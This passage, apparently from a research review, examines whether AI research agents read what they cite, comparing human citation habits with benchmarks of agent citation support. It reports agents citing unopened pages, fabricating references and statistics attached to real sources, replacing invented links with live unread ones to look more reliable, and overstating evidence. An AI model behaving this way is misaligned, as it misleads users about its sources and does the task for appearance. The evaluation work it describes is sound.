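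The tool helps only if the model acts on its results. In an earlier trial, a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds. In the end, 7.5% of its final links were still not live. The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls, rate limits and sites that block automated visitors.

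Checking links this way shows only that a page exists. An agent can replace an invented address with a live one it has never opened, and the report will look more reliable even though the agent has read nothing more. Rao and colleagues also suggest letting agents cite only pages they have visited. Under that rule, Luna would have had to open the other 81% of its ResearcherBench sources or drop the links.

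### Pages that agents found but did not cite

A list of citations can also leave out pages that the agent used. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such pages in about 14,000 answers from search-enabled versions of GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar. The answers date from March and April 2025 and come from LMArena, a site where users compare two models' answers to the same question. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the number of cited pages from the number of pages in the search log and called the difference the attribution gap.

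The median Sonar answer had ten pages in its log and five citations. The median Gemini answer had four pages and no citations, and 92% of Gemini's answers had no clickable citation. The median GPT-4o answer had two pages and two citations.

Strauss and colleagues then estimated the gap for a typical current-affairs question with five search results, using a model with two parts:

$$E[\text{gap}] = P(\text{gap} > 0) \times E[\text{gap} \mid \text{gap} > 0]$$

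The expected gap is the chance that an answer leaves any logged page uncited, multiplied by the average number left uncited when that happens. Sonar and Gemini had almost the same expected gap, at 3.12 and 3.04 pages. Sonar left at least one page uncited 99% of the time, usually about three. Gemini did so 70% of the time, but when it did, it left out more than four of the five pages on average.

These numbers are weaker evidence of reading than the paper's wording suggests. Strauss and colleagues treat every address in the search log as a page the model visited, and they use "consume", "read" and "search" interchangeably. But the model may have received only a snippet of a logged page. The researchers also assume that the provider had already removed irrelevant pages from the log. People skip many search results too, and nobody expects them to cite those. The gap is better understood as the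 number of uncited search results, which may be much larger than the number of sources the model used without credit.

GPT-4o's expected gap was only 0.18 pages, but Strauss and colleagues doubt that it credited its sources any better. They suspect that OpenAI trimmed the logs to little more than the cited pages, and note that 7% of GPT-4o's citations did not appear in its log. The donated chats support this suspicion, because Amani and colleagues found that GPT-4o cited only 17.5% of the pages its searches had returned in those chats. ChatGPT and the programming interface may search differently, but such a large difference suggests that the 2025 logs were incomplete.

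Across all models in the donated chats, ChatGPT cited 13% of its search results, Claude 20%, DeepSeek 34% and Grok 2%. The rate depends on the setting as well as the model, since Grok-4.3 cited 26% when the researchers ran it through its API.

Amani and colleagues also tested whether the uncited pages contained what the answers claimed. They split each answer into single claims and downloaded the pages. A model checked each claim first against the citation beside it, then against the answer's other citations, and finally against the search results the answer didn't cite. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by those uncited results, depending on the system and setting.

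Many claims lack a proper citation, but the models didn't necessarily take them from the uncited pages. When a ChatGPT prompt triggered a search, the search returned about 43 addresses on average, and a common fact will appear on several of them. The model may also have learned the fact in training. The judge also had the downloaded page, while the chat model may have received only a snippet. When three people checked 30 examples, their majority verdict matched the judge's 93% of the time, although they agreed with one another only 78% of the time. The 14% to 53% range is best taken as an upper limit on how often an uncited page was the model's only source among the search results.

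Neither study recorded which of the uncited pages the model had opened. Peec AI, a company that advises website owners on how to appear in AI answers, has published some evidence on this. ChatGPT's Deep Research sends a running record to the user's browser as it works, and Konitzny describes how to capture it in *How ChatGPT Deep Research reads your site*. He says the record includes every search query, every page the agent opens and the raw text it takes from each page.

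Peec AI concluded in June 2026, from sessions recorded in this way, that the agent reads far more pages than it cites and decides what to cite in a separate, later step. According to Peec AI's *how deep research reads your site*, after the agent finds a keyword in a page, it often reopens the page, usually at the matching line. Pages that block OpenAI's search crawler return no text.

Peec AI has a commercial interest in the idea that pages can shape an answer without being cited, and its summary gives no counts of pages read and cited. The recording method is plausible, though, and other researchers could repeat it. If the finding holds, ChatGPT's Deep Research opens many more pages than Luna did with a plain search tool, even though OpenAI makes both. It would still be unclear how many of its cited pages Deep Research opened, since an agent could open thirty pages and cite ten others, giving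 it an open rate of zero.

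## How often do human authors cite works they have not read?

Nobody logs what scientists read, so researchers have estimated it indirectly. The best-known estimate is that only about 20% of the people who cite a paper have read the original. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury, two electrical engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, derived this figure from misprints in citations.

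### Deriving the misprint estimate

Many misprints in reference lists are identical. Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that an author who repeats an earlier misprint probably copied the reference from someone else's list.

Their main example is a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. Of its roughly 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 distinct misprints. The most common one appeared 78 times.

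If *T* is the total number of misprints and *D* the number of distinct ones, then *T* − *D*, or 151, of these citations repeated an earlier mistake. There is no evidence that the other 45 were copies, so Simkin and Roychowdhury presumed that their authors had consulted the original. The share of citers who did so, *R*, is then

$$R \approx \frac{D}{T} = \frac{45}{196} \approx 0.23$$

This is too generous if some of the 45 authors made a new mistake while copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore built a model in which each new author finds the paper in an earlier paper's reference list. The author consults the original with probability *R* and otherwise copies the reference. Either way, the author introduces a new misprint with probability *M*, so *N* citations should contain *D* = *NM* distinct misprints. An author who copies a misprinted reference without adding a new mistake also increases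 the total:

$$\frac{dT}{dN} = M + (1-R)(1-M)\frac{T}{N}$$

After enough citations, the misprinted share *T*/*N* should settle at a constant value, and *dT*/*dN* then equals *T*/*N*. Substituting *M* = *D*/*N* and solving for *R* gives

$$R = \frac{D}{T} \times \frac{N-T}{N-D} = \frac{45}{196} \times \frac{4300-196}{4300-45} \approx 0.22$$

The correction is small because misprints are rare. Dropping the assumption that the share has settled has a larger effect, lowering *R* to 0.17. The first citation was presumably correct, so misprints needed time to spread, and explaining all 196 requires more copying.

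### Does copying a reference mean not reading the paper?

In a follow-up, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury studied twelve well-known papers and found that *D*/*T* ranged from 12% to 58%. Their reported average of 27% is the ratio for all twelve papers pooled, while the plain average of the twelve ratios is 35%. They estimate that, across the scientific literature in general, about a third of citers consult the original, because authors are more likely to come across a little-cited paper directly than through someone else's reference list.

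Critics objected that authors might repeat a misprint by chance. The original paper put the odds of this at one in 10,000 for a four-digit page number with one wrong digit. That is a mistake, since only 36 such misprints are possible (four positions times nine wrong digits), but it hardly affects the conclusion. Even if one misprint in 50 took a particular form by chance, that form would appear about four times among 196 misprints, not the 78 times it did.

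Some authors had repeated their own earlier misprints, and correcting for this raises *D*/*T* for the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper from 23% to 29%. The citation database had also introduced some of the errors. Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up 88 citations that were misprinted in the database, and 16 were correct in the published article.

The weakest step is the inference that people who copied a reference hadn't read the paper. A physicist who studied the paper as a student may still copy the reference from a colleague's list because the list is at hand. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that before the internet, copying from a list saved little effort, and that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the mistake. This doesn't rule out that a copier had read the paper years earlier, and in the follow-up they concede that they can't rigorously prove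 that copiers didn't read it.

Their definition of a reader also errs in the other direction, because it includes anyone who took the reference from a trusted source, such as a heavily used database, even if they never opened the paper. The 20% is therefore an estimate of the share of authors who got the reference from a trusted source. The share who read the paper could be higher or lower.

Copied wording is better evidence than a copied page number. The follow-up describes Hoerman and Nowicke's study of a passage by the philosopher Ortega that two sociologists had quoted with three distortions. Seven later papers cited the sociologists and quoted the same passage. The sample is tiny, but six of the seven repeated all three distortions, evidently without checking the quotation against Ortega's book.

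### What authors say about their own references

For *Status drives how we cite* (2020), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues emailed about 63,000 researchers to ask each about two references in a paper they had published in 2015. The 9,380 who responded rated 17,154 references, 54% of which had a minor or very minor influence on their research choices. Respondents knew no more than the abstract of many of their references.

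Authors knew a reference less well if they had found it late in the project. Their knowledge of the contents was about one point lower on a five-point scale for references found while drafting the manuscript than for those found before the project began. By the drafting stage, they had made most of their decisions and were often searching for papers to justify them, which looks much like post-rationalization.

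However, an author might read a report carefully, take one statistic from it for the introduction, and truthfully say that the study would have been much the same without it. The 54% therefore doesn't measure how many references went unread, or how many had no influence on the text. Only about 15% of the authors who received the email finished the survey, and the others may have different habits.

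In a smaller survey, *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015), 22 respondents (11%) admitted copying citations from another paper's reference list. The true share is probably higher, since few people like to admit this.

Such citations may also have benefits. Bao and Teplitskiy (2023), in *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?*, simulated a scientific community with and without citations that authors add only to persuade. Without them, citations became concentrated on a few top papers, and new work had more trouble displacing old work. But this benefit concerns how scientists distribute their attention, and it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether a citation supports a sentence.

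### Quotation errors in medical journals

Checking whether a cited paper supports a claim is easier than finding out whether the author read it, and medical researchers have been checking citations for support since the 1980s. They call a mismatch a quotation error, even if the author paraphrased the source. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combines 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations. It estimates that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and that 8.0% contain a major error, meaning the source does not support the claim at all.

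One article with a major error stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited a source that never mentioned the condition. A typical minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Ten years earlier, the same two researchers had estimated much higher rates. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reported a total error rate of 25.4% and a major error rate of 11.9%, based on 28 studies. The total rate was higher mainly because many of the studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, and authors cite each reference 1.56 times on average. For studies that gave only the number of references, the 2025 analysis estimated the number of quotations. Applying this method to the original 28 studies gives a total error rate of 17.0%, almost the same as the new figure,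 and the new analysis found no improvement over time. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) also counted errors per quotation and found a rate of 14.5%.

Error rates vary widely between studies. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of the same kind could find a total error rate from 5% to 46%, so 16.9% is a poor estimate for any particular journal.

An error rate also doesn't measure how often authors cite papers they haven't read. Careful readers misremember or misinterpret papers, and authors sometimes move a sentence during revision without moving its reference. Conversely, an author who has read only the abstract can report the main result correctly.

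A citation can be marked wrong even when it accurately reflects what the author read. Many of the studies count it as an error to cite a review for a finding that first appeared elsewhere, and such secondary quotations make up 5.3% of the total. An author who read only the review and cited it would commit this error, but raters would have marked the citation as correct if the author had copied the reference to the original study from the review without opening the study.

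### How repeated citation creates authority

When authors rely on one another's accounts, mistakes can also spread through a whole field. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

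Ten of the most relevant papers contained experimental data. Four of them, all from the same laboratory, supported the claim, and two of those four probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of these six, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Yet 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers went to the four that supported the claim.

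Most of the support passed through review articles that contained no new data. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains of citations that link papers, and found 220,553 that supported the claim and 28 that were critical of it. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95% of all the paths. Counting paths exaggerates the imbalance, because paths multiply much faster than citations. If ten papers each cite all the earlier ones, they make 45 citations but 1,013 paths. The count of individual citations, 636 supportive and 21 critical, is a better measure and still shows a large imbalance.

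Some claims became firmer as authors repeated them. One of the original papers had suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it to support the unqualified claim that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations for this claim about timing, nine pointed to papers that did not address it.

Greenberg did not test whether the amyloid claim is true, and his percentages don't apply to science in general because he chose one claim from one specialty. But *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar citation network among 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. In that network, a paper questioning the operation received only two citations.

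None of the cited reviews mentioned the critical data, so reading the reviews carefully would not have helped. Readers had to go back to the experiments, where they would have found that the supporting evidence came from one laboratory.

### Invented references in published papers

An author can't have read a paper that doesn't exist. In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) searched for references to such papers in 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, all from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. A program compared each reference with the database record for its PubMed number. A language model then screened out mismatches that were only formatting differences, and the program looked for the remaining titles in four large databases, including Google Scholar.

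Of 97.1 million references, 4,046 in 2,810 papers matched no existing publication. The share of papers with at least one such reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and found that the system was right 91% of the time when it flagged a reference as fabricated. A steady rate of false alarms couldn't produce such a steep rise. Topaz and colleagues did not measure how many fabricated references they missed. They may have missed many, because they excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed number. An invented paper has no number of its own, so the audit could catch it only if the reference carried a real paper's number by mistake.

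*GhostCite* (2026) suggests that the problem extends beyond medicine. Of the 56,381 conference papers it covers from 2020 to 2025, 486 (0.86%) cited at least one work that the researchers could not find in any major academic database, even after a manual search.

AI writing tools are the most likely reason for the increase, which became steep in mid-2024, but the audit can't prove this. Topaz and colleagues also list paper mills and deliberate misconduct as possible causes, according to Practical Neurology. Topaz says in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and that many of these are probably honest mistakes by authors who did not check what an AI tool had written. Some of the invented works already appear in other papers' reference lists and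 in systematic reviews, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

Retraction Watch misprints the total of 4,046 as 4,406. Simkin and Roychowdhury studied similar misprints, and any later article that repeats 4,406 probably copied it from Retraction Watch. AI tools make this kind of inference less reliable. According to *sciwrite-lint* (2026), one fabricated citation appeared in 16 independent papers in the *GhostCite* data. Authors who use the same model may receive the same invented reference, so a shared mistake no longer shows that one of them copied from another.

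### Comparing people with agents

The 20% from the misprint studies can't fairly be compared with the open rates of OpenAI's Luna, which were between 9% and 19%. Singha Roy and colleagues had a record of the pages Luna opened during each run, while Simkin and Roychowdhury inferred from misprinted digits where authors had found a reference. A physicist may also have read the paper long before writing, whereas an agent starts each run with only what the model learned in training. An agent that copied correct references from a database's search results without opening the papers would have an open rate of zero but count as a reader under Simkin and Roychowdhury's definition.

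Comparing rates of invented references would be even more misleading. The PubMed audit by Topaz and colleagues found about one invented reference in 24,000, while Rao and colleagues classed 3% to 13% of the web addresses in AI answers as hallucinated. But Rao and colleagues tested raw output, whereas the papers in the audit had been published, so authors, reviewers and editors could already have corrected them. The two studies also looked for different mistakes. Rao and colleagues would count a real paper with an invented web address as hallucinated, but Topaz and colleagues would not call it fabricated, because its title exists.

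Quotation errors offer the fairest comparison between agents and doctors, because raters can check whether the cited document supports a sentence in the same way for both. They would have to count errors per claim, work from the full document, and apply the same definitions of major and minor errors. The human figure of 8.0% could then be compared with the share of an agent's claims that the cited page does not support at all. The 16.9% figure is too high a benchmark for support alone, because it includes some correct claims that cite a review instead of the original study. Both human figures come mostly from peer-reviewed medical research, so they are a much better benchmark for an agent's report on a drug trial than for one on company news.

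## Do the cited pages support the claims attached to them?

Researchers test agents' citations much as medical raters check for quotation errors, but they use programs and model judges (language models that score outputs) for most of the work because the reports contain thousands of citations. Published pass rates range from under 10% to more than 90%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between agents, but a good part comes from how the tests are designed.

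### The claim-and-citation test

A program splits the report into claims, pairs each claim with its citation and fetches the cited page. A model then judges whether the page supports the claim.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench, which requires long reports, and BrowseComp, which requires facts that are hard to find but easy to check. They scored each citation on whether the link works, the page is on topic, and the page supports the specific facts, numbers and dates in the claim. A claim fails the last check if the page contradicts or doesn't mention it, or if the judge is unsure, so a failed claim may still be true.

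For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. Far fewer pages supported the claim, from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of its pages were relevant, but only 48% supported the claim. A reader who only clicks on a few links and glances at the headlines will therefore often trust citations that don't support their claims. The three open models did worse, producing a usable cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions, and between 24% and 51% of their citations passed.

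The published success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which 130 questions can't produce, so each model may have answered only 30 of them. Small differences between models therefore mean little. But the gap between relevance and support is at least 19 percentage points for all 11 models, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Checking every claim against every source

If a claim fails this test, another page in the report's source list may still support it. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, separated these cases by building two tables for each answer. Both have a row for each statement and a column for each listed source. In the citation matrix *C*, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the factual-support matrix *S*, a cell is 1 if a model judge finds that the source supports the statement, whether or not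 the statement cites it. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum C \odot S}{\sum C} \qquad \text{thoroughness} = \frac{\sum C \odot S}{\sum S}$$

where ⊙ multiplies the matrices cell by cell. In the paper's worked example, an answer has seven statements, five sources and seven citations. Four of the citations point to a source that supports the statement, so accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The sources support the statements in ten places altogether, so thoroughness is 4/10.

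The researchers put 303 questions to nine public systems through their websites, and date the results to August 27, 2025. Of these questions, 168 were on debate topics such as alternative energy, and experts in various fields had contributed the other 135. These are the results for the deep research products, along with GPT-5's ordinary web search:

| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
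|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| YouChat ARI | 39.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The abstract of *DeepTRACE* gives the accuracy of deep research systems as 40% to 80%. Every row in the table except the last fits that range, though YouChat ARI fits only after rounding up. The paper's text also gives 40.3% for Gemini, ten points below the figure in the table.

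Accuracy measures only statements that have a citation. Perplexity's product attached about one citation to every five statements, so its 58% accuracy applies to a small part of each report. The last column is meant to account for uncited statements, but it may contain errors. For three of the seven systems, the share of unsupported statements and the share of statements relevant to the question add up to exactly 100%, although their definitions are unrelated. One may have been calculated from the other by mistake. The accuracy figures don't show this pattern and are probably safer to use.

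### Real papers that don't support the claim

Biomedical papers have identifiers that a program can look up, which makes it easier to separate invented sources from misused ones. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) collected 12,553 unsolved biomedical questions and gave models ten search tools, including the PubMed literature database and a registry of clinical trials. Jeong audited the citations of three open models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4). Jeong also tested leading closed models on the hardest questions but did not audit their citations.

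Of 4,863 citations, about 35 (0.7%) had an identifier that matched no record. A model judge then read the title and abstract of the rest. It found that 37.4% supported the claim they were cited for, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% did not support it.

In one case, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine had remained about 91% effective. The figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial in its text, but the identifier it gave was for an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

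Jeong repeated the audit with a judge from a different company, Claude Opus 4.7, and the share of citations with no support fell to 10.6%. The share with full support depended much more on the judge. Opus rated 28.1% of citations as partially supported, which leaves about 61% fully supported, compared with 37% under the first judge.

The range of 10.6% to 15.9% is the closest available comparison to the 8.0% of quotations in medical articles that contain a major error. The agents seem to do somewhat worse than published authors, but the comparison is loose because Jeong's judges read only titles and abstracts.

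### Where support scores go wrong

Evaluators can go wrong at each step of the test, and the mistakes don't all push the score in the same direction.

In Jeong's first version, a bug in the step that splits reports into claims turned about 11% of the claims into bare fragments of references. The judge marked these as unsupported because they contained nothing to assess. Jeong fixed the bug before calculating the final rates.

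Pairing claims with citations requires a rule for sentences that have no link. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If a five-sentence paragraph ends with a link that supports only the last sentence, this rule produces one pass and four failures. A rule that attached the link only to the last sentence would give the same paragraph a perfect score. The first rule matches how people often read a paragraph, but it penalises models that put their links at the end.

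In *FS-Researcher*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that saves pages and notes to files, and ran it with different models on DeepResearch Bench. They measured citation accuracy of 60% with GPT-5 and 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They suspect that GPT-5's habit of putting several citations at the end of a paragraph caused mismatches between claims and sources. The same habit may partly explain OpenAI's lower scores in the comparison of 14 models.

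Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not retrieve about 15% of the cited addresses, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages, and left them out. If those pages accounted for 15% of the citations, the true citation accuracy of GPT-5 Deep Research could be between 67% (if none of them supported the claim) and 82% (if all did). Leaving out dead addresses also makes agents that invent addresses look more accurate than they are, as Rao and colleagues point out.

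Counting every failed lookup as a bad citation also produces errors. Jeong's first check counted temporary refusals by a busy server as missing records, which overstated the rate of invented identifiers more than tenfold. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that an automatic verifier matched human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish works that don't exist from works missing from its databases.

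Even if the fetch succeeds, the judge may not receive the whole page. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters, or less than 800 words, before judging relevance. They don't say whether they did the same for factual support, but their published procedure passes the same page content to both judges. If they did, a claim from the results section of a long paper would fail even if the agent had reported it accurately. Reading only abstracts could cause the same problem in Jeong's audit. But a second check of 149 citations against the full text found 16.1% unsupported, so missing text evidently didn't account for most of the failures.

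### How reliable are the judges?

Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but don't report how often they agreed with it. Even a random sample of that size would leave a margin of error of 10 to 14 percentage points on an agreement rate near 50%. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had people repeat 100 of roughly 80,000 support checks and found what they call a moderate correlation (0.62) with the judge's results.

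The largest comparison is in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a public evaluation run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It compared almost 11,000 human judgments of answers from 45 systems with GPT-4o's judgments. Human assessors working from scratch chose the same label as GPT-4o (full, partial or no support) 56% of the time. Labels assigned at random in the same proportions would have matched about 34% of the time. The assessors found no support in 35% of cases, and GPT-4o in 18%.

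When another person re-examined 537 of the disagreements, they agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor about a third of the time, so leniency by GPT-4o can't explain all of them. Some assessors had overlooked statements in the middle of a passage, although the passages were typically only 500 to 1,000 characters long. Others seem to have relied on what they already knew about the topic. Human labels are therefore a less reliable standard than calibration studies usually assume.

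In Jeong's study, the model judges rejected more citations than the human reader did. The reader, who had no clinical training, checked 50 citations, chosen to include many doubtful cases, and found 6 that didn't support the claim. Opus found 11, and the main judge found 18. Jeong can't tell whether the models were too strict or whether the reader mistook papers on the right topic for papers that supported the claim. Because model judges can be biased in either direction, there is no simple way to correct published scores.

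Model judges are more useful for ranking systems than for judging individual sentences. In the TREC data, the 45 systems ranked in a similar order whether people or GPT-4o judged them (a rank correlation above 0.79), even though they often disagreed about individual sentences.

A yes-or-no label hides further differences. If a claim cites two pages and each supports half of it, a judge who checks one page at a time may fail both. Singha Roy and colleagues point out that smoothing can also go unnoticed, because a conclusion can pass when checked against each cited document separately.

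Scores from different tests are therefore hard to compare. Zhu and colleagues report a citation accuracy of 78% for Google's Deep Research on DeepResearch Bench, but its accuracy in DeepTRACE was 50%. Rao and colleagues report that the best system on DRACO, a set of 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity, scored only 65% for citation quality. Scores also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5 scored 35% on DeepResearch Bench in an open research system from LangChain, and 60% in the one Zhu and colleagues built.

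### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two models could search by capping tool calls at seven different levels. They measured the share of citations that supported the claims attached to them.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
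| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

They report an average fall in support of about 42%, but this is in percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude). Relative to its starting level, support fell by 79% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Claude, an average of 53%.

They attribute this to information overload. As the number of sources grows, a model can still find relevant pages but more often mixes up which page contained which fact. The other two scores, for working links and relevance, fit this explanation because both stayed above 92% at every level.

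The shape of the decline fits less well with the idea that too many calls overwhelm the model. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls, and most of the rest between 100 and 150. It lost only nine points as the limit rose from 10 to 100, and it is hard to see why 10 calls would overwhelm a model that does almost as well with 100. In the main comparison, the leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%. If those counts are per question, it did better there than at any limit above two calls in this experiment.

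Chance may account for some of this. The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage, but it could be small. GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 passes out of 14, and Claude's 80% could be 4 out of 5, though larger multiples fit equally well. If GPT-5.4's starting figure does come from 14 citations, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 92%. The early drop would then probably be real but could be much smaller than 33 points, and Claude's gradual decline would be less certain.

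The claims probably changed as well. An agent with two calls can't write much more than a short answer from a page or two, while an agent with 150 can fill a report with specific figures, any of which the cited page might not support. Longer reports may also contain more uncited sentences, which the evaluators' rule pairs with the next citation. An agent that reads further into long documents will also cite more facts from beyond the first 5,000 characters, and if the judge received only that much text, this better reading would have lowered the score. All three effects would reduce measured support without affecting links or relevance, so they could also explain the pattern that Onweller and colleagues take as evidence of overload.

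Combining documents is another possible cause, and some direct evidence supports this. Hirsch and colleagues compared what each component of an agent wrote with the text it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 4% of extracts from a single document had a mistake, compared with 62% of summaries that merged all the documents returned for a query. An agent has to start merging as soon as it has more than one or two pages, which would explain a steep early drop better than volume does.

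Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's report-writing component the original extracts instead of merged notes. The share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The first gain could be due to chance, since the standard errors are about four points, but the change didn't require the agent to search less. This suggests developers should look at how agents pass text along before limiting how much they search.

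To test overload properly, researchers would have to keep the claims fixed and vary only the number of other pages in the model's context. Until then, we can reasonably conclude that GPT-5.4's citations got worse when it searched more, but not that the volume of information caused the decline.

### Why support and reading come apart

Even when a cited page supports a claim, the agent may not have read it. *MagTrace* found that models can cite real papers from memory, so the model may have learned both the fact and its usual source in training. The three models in Jeong's audit answered between 20% and 31% of 1,969 questions without using any tool. If such an answer contains a correct citation, it passes the support test even though the agent didn't search or open a page. The fact may also have come from a search snippet, which the agent can see without opening the page.

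A cited page can support a claim by chance, because documents on the same subject tend to repeat the same facts. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) altered citations in US federal court documents so that they would no longer fit. Annotators agreed that the altered citation was off point in only 84% to 88% of cases, and some of the remaining citations may still have supported the sentence. Even if the agent opened a supporting page, checking whether the page supports the claim can't show that the agent based the claim on it.

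An unsupported claim is equally weak evidence that the agent didn't open the cited page. The agent may have misreported a page it read, or read the right page and linked to the wrong one, as may have happened with the vaccine trial. The page may also have changed between the agent's visit and the evaluator's.

Hirsch and colleagues could separate some of these cases because they judged claims against the text in the agents' logs instead of fetching the pages again. In ModelScope's MS-Agent, only 28.5% of the sentences that needed a citation had adequate support from the pages they cited. Only about 11% of the traced errors were sentences that went beyond the material the writing component had received. In most of the others, the component had text that supported the sentence but lost or garbled the citation, sometimes by citing the number of an internal note instead of a document. TrajectoryKit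 scored even lower, at 7.1%, but 95% of its errors were unsupported content, typically a precise statistic that the model had made up and attached to a real source.

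## What is lost when an agent works from snippets and summaries?

Singha Roy and colleagues call a claim smoothed if it draws on combined evidence and some of that evidence supports at least part of it, but the whole claim is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. A conclusion that draws on several documents can be smoothed even if it passes a support test against each of them. They developed a method called SmoothScore to catch such conclusions.

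An agent that works from snippets rarely sees a paper's limitations, so it seems bound to overstate the findings. But a model can also overstate a paper it has received in full. To find out how much reading matters, researchers have to vary what the model receives while keeping everything else the same, which they have only partly managed so far.

### How SmoothScore works

A language model, GPT-5-mini, first extracts a report's main conclusions, usually between four and eight. It copies them with their hedges and conditions, since dropping a "may" would overstate the report's claim. One question in the study asked whether it is more promising to train models on images by converting pictures into tokens and treating them like words, or by building on a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, which generates a picture by gradually removing noise. Luna concluded that tokens looked more promising.

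GPT-5-mini then goes through the full text of every cited document twice. On one pass it collects findings that support the conclusion, and on the other it collects whatever a skeptical reader would weigh against it. If *D* is the set of documents cited anywhere in the report, the evidence on a conclusion *c* is

$$E(c) = \bigcup_{d \in D} \big(\text{Extract}_{+}(c,d) \cup \text{Extract}_{-}(c,d)\big)$$

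Both passes found evidence about Luna's conclusion in the same paper, which describes a token-based model called Emu3. The supporting pass found that people rated Emu3's pictures higher than those of SDXL, a diffusion model. The skeptical pass found a table in which Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on GenEval, an automatic test of image generation. An agent given only the first result would have had no reason to doubt the conclusion.

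The model then groups the findings by aspect, meaning the part of the question they address. This puts comparable results side by side. Both Emu3 results go under how tokens compare with diffusion in performance and efficiency. Other findings concern how well each approach fits the way developers already train language models.

Finally, a stronger model, GPT-5, scores each conclusion from 1 to 5 by how much an editor would have to change it to make it faithful to the evidence.

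| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat, and leave the conclusion as it is |
| 3 | Change the scope, certainty or comparison, though the general direction survives |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially, or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as material smoothing and 4 or more as severe. Luna's conclusion about image tokens scored 4 because several papers it cited reported that diffusion or hybrid models scaled better or needed less computing power.

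The judge considers more than the number of findings on each side. Another report predicted that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, would become a mainstream part of training reasoning models. GPT-5-mini found 61 items in favour and 77 against, but the claim scored only 2. Successes of other methods did little to weaken the claim because it didn't rule them out.

The judge's instructions are somewhat inconsistent. They first base the score on the smallest revision that would repair the claim, but later base it on the balance of evidence rather than the type of revision. A score of 3 can therefore mean that an agent left out an important condition or that it took one side in an open dispute.

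### How common is smoothing?

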